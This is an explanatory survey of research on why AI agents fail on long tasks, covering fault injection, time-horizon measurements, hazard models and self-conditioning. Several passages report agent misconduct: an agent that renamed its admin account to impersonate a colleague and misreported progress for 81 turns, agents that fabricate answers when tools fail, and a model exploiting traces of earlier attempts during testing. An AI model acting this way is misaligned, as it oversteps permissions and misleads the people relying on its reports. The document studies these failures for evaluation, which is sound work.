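# Why AI Agents Fail on Long Tasks When Plans Are Corrupted, Tools Break or Requirements Change

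## What long tasks ask of an agent and how tests disturb them

An AI agent is a large language model (a program trained on text to produce more text) that works in a loop, where it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses the next action. It acts through software tools such as a file system, a database, a web browser or an email account. Unlike a chatbot without tools, which answers a question and stops, an agent can find the file, run the query, correct the program and send the message. People now give agents jobs that take dozens to thousands of actions.

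Things can go wrong during a task that long. A database might return only half its rows, a colleague might edit the same document, the client might change their mind, or the agent might record a wrong number and rely on it an hour later. Researchers study such cases through fault injection, in which they deliberately cause a failure or introduce a wrong value during a run and observe how the agent responds.

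### The loop and the software around it

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Ordinary software first assembles a prompt containing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and produces either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user, which ends the turn whether or not the work is finished.

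The harness is the software that builds the prompt, runs the tools and decides when to stop. A step is one action and its result, and a trajectory is the full sequence of steps in one run. Papers differ on whether the agent includes the harness. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats the two as separate, while *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus its harness. Here, "agent" means the model working in its loop, without the harness, but any test score measures the two together.

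Every model has a context window that limits how long the prompt can grow. It is the maximum number of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) for a single call, counting input and output together. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. The harness usually deals with this through compaction, which replaces the long history with a shorter summary. In early versions of Codex the user had to ask for compaction, but Bolin writes that the harness now does it automatically once the history passes a set limit. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, has the model summarise its own history. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, the summary keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and the agent continues with that summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic warns in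 the same guide that overly aggressive compaction can remove a detail whose importance becomes clear only later.

Agents also keep notes in files outside the context window and read them when needed. Anthropic has built harnesses that pass files from one session to the next. Both methods make later steps depend on text the agent wrote earlier, which may be wrong or out of date.

### The record and the world

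The record is the history that the harness shows the agent, made up of the agent's actions, the results returned to it, and its notes. The world is the actual state of the files, databases and services that the agent acts on. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the difference with a flight booking. The agent may say in its last message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

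The agent's record of the task can differ from the actual state even when the agent has made no mistake. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a set of fault-injection tests, blocks a change to an airline reservation while the tool still returns "success". The record now shows a successful update, but the reservation has not changed. The agent can discover this only by looking up the reservation again.

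In a long task, much of an agent's work is keeping its record of the task accurate as things change. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) says an agent must keep track of the current requirements, the actions it has completed, the files and other products it has made, and the facts it has discovered. Any one of these can become outdated while the others stay correct.

### An invented example

Suppose a manager asks an agent to arrange a training day on 14 May: book a room, order lunch for everyone who has signed up, spend at most €600 on it, and send invitations. Here is an undisturbed run.

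| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write a plan in the notes file | Saved |
| 2 | Search the shared drive for the sign-up sheet | One file found |
| 3 | Open the sheet | 24 names |
| 4 | Note "24 attending" | Saved |
| 5 | Search for rooms free on 14 May | Oak Room (30 seats), Elm Room (26 seats) |
| 6 | Book the Oak Room | Confirmed |
| 7 | Fetch the caterer's price list | €20 per lunch |
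| 8 | Calculate the cost | €480 |
| 9 | Order 24 lunches | Order number |
| 10 | Email the 24 invitations | Sent |
| 11 | Look up the booking and the order | Both present |
| 12 | Report to the manager | Run ends |

Each of these steps is easy. Any difficulty arises because they depend on each other. The number found at step 3 determines the room size, the cost, the order and the invitation list.

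### Why no single number measures length

The office task takes twelve steps and makes three lasting changes outside the agent's own notes (the booking, the order and the emails). It might take the agent two minutes and a person an hour. These four numbers all measure the task's length, and one can rise without the others.

Test designers measure the length of a task in different ways. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, describes one benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that averages 20 rounds of interaction and another whose runs average more than 400 tool calls and 200,000 tokens. *SkillHorizon* (2026) sorts business tasks into five bands, from 64,000 to 1 million tokens, according to the measured workload of a reference solution. Wang and colleagues contrast a simulated vending business, where each decision is simple but runs exceed 20 million tokens, with a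 research benchmark that gives agents up to eight hours of elapsed time. Task length can also be measured by the time a person would need. An agent's time horizon is the length, measured this way, of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

A long task differs from a long prompt. Chen and colleagues distinguish between the number of sequential actions a task needs, the number of tokens a model can take in at once, and whether a system keeps information from one step or session to the next. A harness that summarises heavily can complete a long task with a small context window, and a model with a very large window may still start every session with no memory of the last.

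A run can also be long because the agent keeps failing. Wang and colleagues distinguish the horizon a task requires from the horizon a run reaches, since repeated failures can turn a job of twenty operations into eighty. They recount a run from a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent, logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for an answer. In 98 actions over 22 minutes, it made only two lasting changes, the renamed account and the misdirected message.

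So a chart of success against observed run length mixes two effects: longer tasks give more chances to fail, and failing makes runs longer. Measuring length by a reference solution or by human working time avoids the second effect. Wang and colleagues set no numerical threshold and call a task long-horizon if success depends on the agent keeping track of the current state, keeping linked pieces of work consistent, or recovering from problems over many rounds of interaction. The office task would qualify under that definition even though it has only twelve steps.

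### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three terms that engineers of dependable computers use for things going wrong. A fault is the cause of an error, which is an incorrect state inside the system. A failure occurs when the service the user receives departs from the correct service. An agent fails in this sense when it does not do the task as specified.

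Suppose that at step 3 the sign-up sheet returns only the first 12 of its 24 rows. This cut-off result is the fault. The agent then notes "12 attending", which is the error, and orders 12 lunches, which is the failure. The fault can also be the agent's own, as when the sheet returns all 24 names and the agent miscounts them.

Many errors never cause a failure. The agent may overwrite the wrong value before anything depends on it, or may never need it. An agent with "12 attending" in its notes might still book the Oak Room, which seats everyone, so the error wouldn't affect the booking. If it reopens the sheet before ordering, it can correct the number. A test that checks only the final result therefore cannot distinguish an agent that avoided an error from one that made it and recovered.

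A run can also fail even when its result is correct. For example, an agent might book the right room for the training day by cancelling another team's meeting, which it wasn't allowed to do. Wang and colleagues therefore include authorised actions and a resource budget in a task's specification, along with the desired end state.

### How researchers disturb a run

One kind of disturbance corrupts the plan or the memory. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) took runs that had otherwise succeeded and edited entries in the agent's stored notes at different points. In the office task, a similar edit might change the 24 in the notes to 14 after step 4. The sheet on the shared drive still contains 24 names, but the agent has no obvious reason to open it again.

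Tools can also fail. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) injects nine types of fault, including timeouts, locked databases, missing files, denied permissions, garbled output and results with some of the data missing. A fault is loud if it produces an error message, as the caterer's website does at step 7, and silent if the result looks normal, as the 12-row sheet does. Faults also differ in whether retrying clears them. In the paper's tests, a timeout, a network error or a locked database clears on half of the retries, but a denied permission never clears, so the agent has to find another route or report that the data is unavailable.

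The requirements or the surroundings may change while the agent is working. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, alters the software and services an agent relies on, revises its goal, or leaves it with evidence that describes an earlier state or belongs to a different request. In the office example, the goal would change if the manager wrote after step 8 to ask for a ground-floor room because one participant uses a wheelchair. The agent would have to replace the booking but keep the headcount and the price, which are still valid. The surroundings would change if a burst pipe closed the Oak Room after step 6 and nobody told the agent.

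Finally, instructions may contradict each other. Suppose the lunches cost €480. The company's standing instructions require approval from the finance department for any order above €400, but the manager writes, "Order today, don't wait for finance." Harnesses help somewhat by giving each item in the prompt a role. Bolin ranks the roles in OpenAI's system, from highest priority to lowest, as system, developer, user and assistant, so a rule from the company that built the agent outranks a request from the person using it. The ranking does not help if the manager's own message contains both instructions. The agent then has to pick one, ask which to follow, or report that it cannot satisfy both.

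These disturbances all imitate ordinary accidents. Avižienis and colleagues separate malicious faults, which someone introduces to do harm, from nonmalicious ones such as mistakes, bad decisions and worn-out hardware. An attacker could also plant a false note or a misleading tool result, but would choose the most damaging place for it and try again if it failed. An agent that copes well with accidents may still be easy to attack, and security research treats such attacks separately.

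### What a sound stress test needs

An agent that fails after a fault might have failed anyway, so Kaynar and colleagues run every task in a clean version as well as with each fault that fits it. They repeat each condition three times because the same model can act differently on the same task. Every run starts in a fresh copy of the environment, so the agent can't see traces of earlier attempts. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic found its model Claude gaining an advantage by reading such traces in the project's version history. A matched continuation gives a closer comparison by saving a run midway and continuing it twice, once undisturbed and once with a change.

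The tester must also decide where the disturbance enters. Kaynar and colleagues specify a tool and, if needed, a piece of text in the request, and the fault fires on the first matching call. But the agent chooses its own path and may never make that call, as happened in 118 of their 2,100 runs with a planned fault. A fault can also fire without changing anything. For example, cutting rows from a result has no effect when there is only one row. He and colleagues count a fault as triggered only if the intervention takes effect and the false information reaches the agent. Without such a rule, some runs that look like recoveries are ones the fault never disturbed.

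Timing the changes is similarly difficult. Huang and colleagues schedule each change at nine positions, from 10% to 90% of the way through the relevant part of a reference solution. The tested agent need not follow that solution, so a change scheduled at the same position can occur when one agent is nearly done and another is still reading files.

The task must also remain solvable. If the sign-up sheet is the only list of participants and it stays locked, no agent can order the right number of lunches, and the test can measure only whether the agent admits this. Kaynar and colleagues build an alternative path into every task, which in the office example might be a second copy of the sign-ups in another folder. Huang and colleagues require every change to be recoverable, meaning that the agent still has a valid way to finish with the tools it has. They also require every change to be relevant,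 meaning that ignoring it can make an otherwise successful run fail. He and colleagues set a stricter condition for silent faults, requiring that the agent be able to find evidence against the false value with its normal tools before it first uses that value.

*Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes task completion as reaching a desired state or meeting set criteria. For the office task, the tester should check the room calendar, the caterer's order book and the outbox, whatever the message at step 12 contains. Anthropic advises against requiring a particular sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not foresee. If the requirements change midway, the tester should score the agent against the final ones. Huang and colleagues also check that the agent has preserved work that is still valid and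 avoided prohibited side effects. A test that checked only for a ground-floor room could miss a duplicate lunch order.

A pass-or-fail score still hides whether an agent that failed admitted it. Kaynar and colleagues sort final answers into correct ones, fabrications (wrong or unsupported answers that the agent states as fact) and honest failures, in which the agent does not get the result and does not claim to have it. An agent that orders 12 lunches and reports that all participants have food has fabricated its answer. An agent that stops at step 4 and reports that it could not get a complete sign-up list has failed honestly, and the manager still has time to order lunch.

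## How success falls as a task gets longer

### Multiplying the chance of a good step

The simplest model treats a long task as a chain of n steps. The agent gets each step right with probability p, the outcome of one step doesn't affect the next, and a single mistake makes the run fail. The chance of finishing is p^n. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would finish the twelve-step office task in 89% of runs, but a 100-step task in only 37%.

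The same formula gives an agent's horizon, the longest task it completes at a chosen success rate s. Solving p^n = s for n gives n = ln(s)/ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Success at 100 steps | Success at 1,000 steps | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | under 0.01% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

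When errors are rare, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors has a horizon ten times as long. On a test of single steps, the same improvement could be a rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.9%, which is easy to overlook.

The weakest assumption is that one mistake ruins the run, because agents can find mistakes by rereading a file, rerunning a test or looking up a booking, and then fix them. Suppose an agent repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes straight away. Only 0.1% of its steps now leave a lasting mistake, and its 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to 693, even though its first attempts are no better. The formula still works if p is the chance that a step leaves no lasting mistake.

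The formula doesn't hold when later checks can correct earlier mistakes. If a check at the end rescued half of all failed runs, success at 100 steps would rise from 37% to 68%, and it would never fall below 50%, however long the task. No value of p gives that curve. A real check would probably rescue a smaller share of the longest runs, since they contain more mistakes. Success can also fall faster than the formula predicts, because mistakes aren't always independent. Sinha and colleagues found that models make more mistakes when the record of their work already contains mistakes they made, an effect called self-conditioning.

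### Measuring length in human time

Steps are hard to compare between, say, fixing a program and training a model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures length by the time a human expert needs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation first estimates this time for every task and then fits a curve for each agent that predicts success from it. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* adds that most models attempt each task about eight times and that the curve is logistic (S-shaped) in the logarithm of human time. As a formula, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

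S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls and h is the 50% time horizon, the human time at which the agent succeeds on half of its attempts. An agent with a horizon of 12 hours need not work for 12 hours itself. It may take far less time, and it still fails some tasks that take people an hour.

The best model in METR's original 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, and horizons were doubling about every seven months. They grew faster after that. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12 hours. The 12-hour estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

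Cotra, who works at METR, gives several reasons for that width. The suite has few very long tasks, and METR has more often had to guess how long those would take a person. Opus 4.6 also solved so much of the suite that few tasks were left for finding where its success rate drops to half. Analysis choices affect the estimate more when the data are this limited. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a mistake in its curve-fitting had cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. A January revision had been less disruptive. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on an enlarged suite, and most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals.

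The human times are also uncertain. METR uses the average time of the people who succeeded and treats it as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but individual models' horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

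The same proportional increase in time horizon can require different gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

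METR published a larger update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. In one of the open-ended tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 predates this update and comes from the older suite, so it doesn't describe the newest models or work that depends heavily on judgement.

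### Half-lives and hazard rates

A time horizon is one point on the curve of success rate against task length. People who deploy agents usually need more than 50% reliability, so they also need to know the rest of the curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a simple model based on the hazard rate, the chance of failing at the next moment given no failure so far. If the hazard rate is constant, the success rate for a task of length t is S(t) = 0.5^(t/h), where h is the 50% time horizon. This is p^n again, with human minutes in place of steps. The success rate halves each time the task gets longer by h, so h is a half-life, as in radioactive decay.

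If the hazard is constant, meaning the agent is equally likely to fail at every point in a task, its 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) determines all its other horizons. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times as long (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)), the 90% horizon about a seventh as long, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, that would mean just under four hours at 80% and about ten minutes at 99%. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

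METR's data roughly fitted an exponential curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon, whereas the curve predicts about a third. Ord judged that the curve fitted about as well overall as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two, but he didn't run a formal comparison. He took the fit to suggest that tasks consist of many subtasks which must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes.

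Human success fell more slowly. People completed about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half. A constant hazard would then predict 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but people completed more than 20% of them. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks. The curve might also just reflect a mix of people with different abilities.

In a February 2026 blog post, Ord revised the hypothesis and concluded that agents' hazard rates decline as a task goes on. Analysts had by then fitted Weibull curves, S(t) = exp(−(t/c)^b), where c sets the scale and b the shape. The hazard is constant when b is 1 and declines when b is below 1. Fergus Hamilton had found values of b between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. With b at 0.7, doubling the length of a task lowers the success rate from 50% to 32%, whereas a constant hazard would lower it to 25%. If such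 curves described individual runs, an agent that got through the first hour would be less likely to fail in the second than it was in the first.

### Why a curve across tasks cannot settle the question

The curves compare different tasks of different lengths, though, so Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that they can't show how risk changes within a task. Ord raised a version of this problem in a 2025 footnote, and demographers have known about it for decades. Frail people tend to die first, so a group's death rate can fall over time even if no individual's risk does.

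Suppose, as an invented example, that half of the tasks at every length are easy, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The hazard is constant in every task.

| Human time | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 50% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 25% | 55% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 6% | 38% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0.4% | 25% |

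The agent's hazard never declines during any task, although the last column alone makes it look as if it does. Extending the one-hour result at a constant hazard predicts 6% success at eight hours, but the actual figure is 25%. Almost all of those eight-hour successes come from easy tasks.

Zhao proves that this problem is general, because any METR-style curve with b of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. Zhao then considers a broader model in which all tasks share one underlying pattern of risk, scaled by each task's difficulty, a multiplier statisticians call frailty. The hazard within a task falls over time if its exponent, a, is below 1 and rises if a is above 1. Any value of a from b upwards can produce the same success curve. A fitted b of 0.7 therefore rules out values of a below 0.7, but the hazard within a task could still be falling, constant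 or rising. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and varied difficulty, the standard fit gave an exponent of 0.53, which an analyst would normally read as a steeply falling hazard.

Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length also affect how a horizon should be interpreted. Jonas Moss showed in February 2026 that, once these differences are taken into account, the 80% horizon changes by about a factor of ten depending on whether it refers to a task of typical difficulty or the average over all tasks of that length.

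### What repeated runs add

Running the same task several times helps distinguish the two explanations. The usual measure is pass^k, the probability that k independent runs of the same task all succeed. Two agents that each succeed in 75% of runs look the same if each task is run only once, but their pass^8 can differ. If one agent always solves three quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest, its pass^8 is 75%. If the other agent has a 75% chance on every task, its pass^8 is 10%.

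To estimate pass^k from a fixed set of runs, evaluators calculate the share of possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. If a task has six successes in eight runs, both runs succeeded in 15 of the 28 possible pairs, so the estimated pass^2 for that task is 54%. Averaging these estimates over tasks gives the overall pass^2 score.

Zhao's main positive result links this curve to the hazard. In the table above, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 84% of the time for easy tasks and 25% for hard ones, or 55% on average. A single two-hour run has exactly the same average success rate. With a constant hazard, two successes at one length are always as likely as one success at double the length, whatever the mix of difficulties. In general, pass^2 at length t equals single-run success at length 2^(1/a) × t, which is less than double t if the hazard rises within a task and more than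 double if it falls.

In METR's data, a model's repeated runs on the same task tend to have the same outcome. Nguyen and Fithian found that the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría found that the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the length for a single success. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter, so taken at face value, this result suggests that the hazard rises during a task.

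Zhao reanalysed both of METR's public releases and found no reliable sign of a declining hazard in any of the main analyses. This is weaker than evidence that hazards don't decline. The results did favour a rising hazard for some of the strongest models. In the first release, they did so for all five models with horizons of at least 100 minutes when the analysis compared only runs from different batches. In the second, they did so for three of the five such models with enough data. When the analysis included only tasks that people had been timed on, the results favoured a rising hazard for none of ten models.

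These estimates assume that runs of the same task are independent once its difficulty is taken into account, and that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones. The data do not confirm either assumption. The first could be false if, for example, a server problem affects a whole batch of runs.

Interpreting the curve as risk over time also requires assuming that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a complete one-hour task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. It could easily be false, since a longer task might begin with a longer specification or a larger codebase.

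A tester usually cannot tell from end results alone whether the prefix assumption is false. Suppose an agent completes 90% of 24-step tasks and 50% of 48-step tasks. On the longer tasks, it may get through the first 24 steps just as often and fail later, or it may make more errors from the start, which would violate the assumption. Both would produce the same two scores. Zhao proves that whenever success falls with length on every task, some model that satisfies the assumption fits the end results perfectly, even if the assumption is false. Some patterns do contradict it, such as a higher success rate on longer tasks, but making the early steps of long tasks harder normally doesn't produce them. The tester therefore has to measure success partway through the run, at a checkpoint chosen in advance.

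### The same steps inside a longer task

Zhao ran four experiments of this kind and preregistered the main analyses. In each problem, a model received a starting number and two lists. At every step, it had to multiply the previous value by the next entry in one list and add the next entry in the other. All values stayed between 0 and 9, so the arithmetic was easy and a program could check every step. The 24-step version of each problem was the first 24 steps of its 48-step version. Zhao used 100 new problems in each experiment and ran each problem eight times at each length.

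The measure was the share of runs in which all the shared steps were correct. Three experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and the fourth used longer chains and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b.

| Experiment | Shared steps | Loss of accuracy on them in the longer task (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, Qwen3-8B | 24 of 48 | 15.5 points (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Replication, same settings | 24 of 48 | 14.0 points (9.8 to 18.4) |
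| Replication, recommended settings | 24 of 48 | 12.8 points (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Breakdown of causes, Qwen3-8B | 24 of 48 | 9.5 points (5.1 to 14.1) |
| Second model, gpt-oss-20b | 48 of 96 | 31.5 points (26.0 to 36.7) |

The prefix assumption failed in every experiment. In the pilot, for example, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there, compared with 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48.

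For Qwen3-8B with the recommended settings, extending the task from 24 to 48 steps did not affect the first six steps, and most of the added failures came just before step 24. The failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48.

Asking for twice as many steps also doubled the length of the lists in the prompt. To separate the two effects, Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the long lists but added a sentence telling it to stop after the first 24 values. The longer lists lowered the score by 11.5 points. Requesting more steps with the lists held fixed lowered it by a further 1.3, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the added sentence raised it by 3.3, for a total loss of 9.5. The extra list entries came to only 144 tokens, which is tiny by the standards of research on long prompts.

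For gpt-oss-20b, longer lists again accounted for the largest part of the loss, at 16.9 points or about half of the total. Asking for more steps also mattered this time, accounting for 11.4 points. Some of that may come from the 69 of 800 long runs that gave no readable answer. Even if all 69 had been correct on the shared steps, the total loss would still have been at least 22.8 points.

The experiment doesn't show why longer lists lower accuracy. The model may find it harder to pick out the right entry, or the extra text it writes may be the cause, since longer lists led Qwen3-8B to write 1.42 times as much. Mistakes carried from one step to the next don't fully explain the drop in accuracy. In another version, Zhao wrote out every calculation in full, so that no step depended on an earlier answer or needed a lookup, and accuracy on the first 24 steps still fell by 3.6 points in the longer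 task.

The experiments also allow a direct test of the hazard within a run, without a prefix assumption. If the hazard is constant or falling, the chance of getting 48 steps right should be at least the square of the chance of getting 24 right. For Qwen3-8B, it was 50 to 63 percentage points below that square, so the risk was higher in the second half for at least some problems. But when Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24, its error rate returned to that of a short task.

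These were arithmetic chains with no tools or changing surroundings, so they show that the prefix assumption can fail but not whether it fails for METR's tasks. Zhao recommends that benchmarks record whether each run is still correct at set checkpoints and include some tasks at two lengths.

### Where agents break down in four domains

HORIZON, a benchmark released in April 2026, lengthens tasks in which agents act on an environment. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 trajectories from over 700 tasks in four domains: websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They define a task's length as the fewest useful actions needed to complete it. For example, finding and buying headphones under $200 takes eight.

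The benchmark lengthens tasks in two ways. Depth extension inserts steps that the agent cannot skip, such as one or two permission checks in an operating-system task or two or three filtering operations in a database task. The web and robot tasks use breadth extension, which joins several independent tasks into one. The combined task can take more actions than its parts did separately. For example, a robot that has stacked some cubes may need to check that they are still in place before it moves the next object.

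For GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, success held steady or declined gently over the first few extensions, then dropped sharply towards near-total failure. Success collapsed after very few extensions on web tasks and declined steeply from the start on robot tasks, but held up for longer on operating-system and database tasks. The gap between the two models almost closed after the drop, except on robot tasks. Both models date from 2025, so current agents may break down at different points.

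A plateau followed by a sharp drop doesn't look like p^n, which falls most in its first steps. But this shape isn't enough to infer a rising hazard, because the horizontal axis counts extensions, and extensions can add different numbers of actions. The scores also have Zhao's problem, since they record only whether the agent completed the whole task. They can't show whether agents failed in the added parts or on steps they had managed in the shorter version.

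Wang, Bai and colleagues had a language model label failed trajectories using seven categories. Four categories cover problems during execution and made up 72.5% of the labels: disturbances in the environment, misread instructions, planning errors and earlier mistakes that build up. The other three made up 27.5%: false assumptions, information lost from memory, and what the researchers call catastrophic forgetting, in which the agent ignores a constraint that is still in its context. In one example, an agent shopping for a new product set the right filter but, after many pages, put a renewed one in the cart.

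On a sample of 40 failed runs, the model's labels matched a human expert's well, with a kappa of 0.84 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Two human experts agreed less with each other, with a kappa of 0.61, so the boundaries between categories are partly a matter of judgement.

Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. They argue that an early planning error affects everything after it and becomes hard to undo, and that agents lose track of constraints more easily as the history grows. This explanation is plausible, but their main chart of failure types divides the runs by domain, so it shows that these failures are common but not how their share changes with task length.

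## How an agent's own mistakes spread through a run

A mistake usually affects later steps because they depend on it, as the lunch order in the office task depends on the headcount. A record full of errors might also make the model less accurate on steps that don't depend on them, an effect called self-conditioning. The two effects are hard to tell apart in ordinary agent runs, so the clearest evidence for self-conditioning comes from a task simple enough to score step by step.

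### Self-conditioning in a running sum

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. Because the model is given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge it needs (the dictionary), it only has to carry out the steps. A turn counts as correct if the total changes by the right amount, so carrying an old mistake forward doesn't lower the score. For example, if the model has reported 50 instead of 40 and the next word is worth 7, then 57 is correct.

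Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Even so, within 15 turns the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, whereas the p^n formula assumes it stays constant.

This decline could come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the first turn even when the history contained no errors, and that loss must come from length. With the length unchanged, accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, so self-conditioning adds to the effect of length.

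Larger models were less affected by length. Given an error-free history, three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3) were almost perfect at turn 100, but their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because language models learn largely by predicting the most likely continuation of a text. After a long series of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation. Larger models are better at picking up patterns from their context, which helps them follow worked examples but also makes them more likely to continue a series of mistakes.

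Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, which write out their reasoning before each answer, were an exception. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues give two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success at a task, may have made these models less likely to continue patterns in the history. Alternatively, the models may treat each turn more independently because the setup removes the reasoning from earlier turns. The reasoning that the researchers inspected didn't refer back to earlier answers, which fits the second explanation.

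Prompting other models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. The researchers also tried deleting those models' earlier reasoning from the history, but the models then stopped reasoning, so the experiment couldn't show which explanation is right.

Two simple remedies had mixed results. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped a lot because each new total depends only on the last one, but an agent on a longer job may need something from step 3 at step 300. Asking models to recheck their previous total helped the Gemma3 models at first, until the extra text filled their context windows. It made almost no difference to the Qwen3 thinking models, which sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

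### Do real agents do this?

Sinha and colleagues also searched annotated failures from three agent benchmarks for runs in which the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in 20% of the failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These estimates are loose, since they include cases where an agent misjudged its progress because of something it had written earlier, which could be ordinary dependence on a wrong value rather than self-conditioning.

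Mistakes cluster in real runs. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, collected 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, and human annotators marked the first mistake in each. In the two domains with labels for every step, a step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. That ratio combines several causes. Later steps build on earlier ones, and hard tasks produce more mistakes throughout, so wrong steps would often follow each other even if no model ever self-conditioned, meaning that it made more mistakes because its context contained earlier ones.

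Later experiments with reasoning models also make the Qwen3 exception look narrower. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 such models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to verify each solution before solving the problem themselves. On ten fairly hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B solved 65% with no wrong solution in its context, 41% with one and 30% with two. GPT-5's accuracy fell much less, from 89% to 88% with one wrong solution and 86% with two, although on a similar set from 2025 it fell from 88% to 82% with one.

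Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy. Cheng and colleagues examined why in the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. After seeing a wrong draft, the models wrote answers that were closer to it in structure than answers written from scratch. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports a similar tendency on multiple-choice science questions. After seven open-weight models saw mistakes in the conversation, more than 75% of their wrong choices repeated one of those mistakes.

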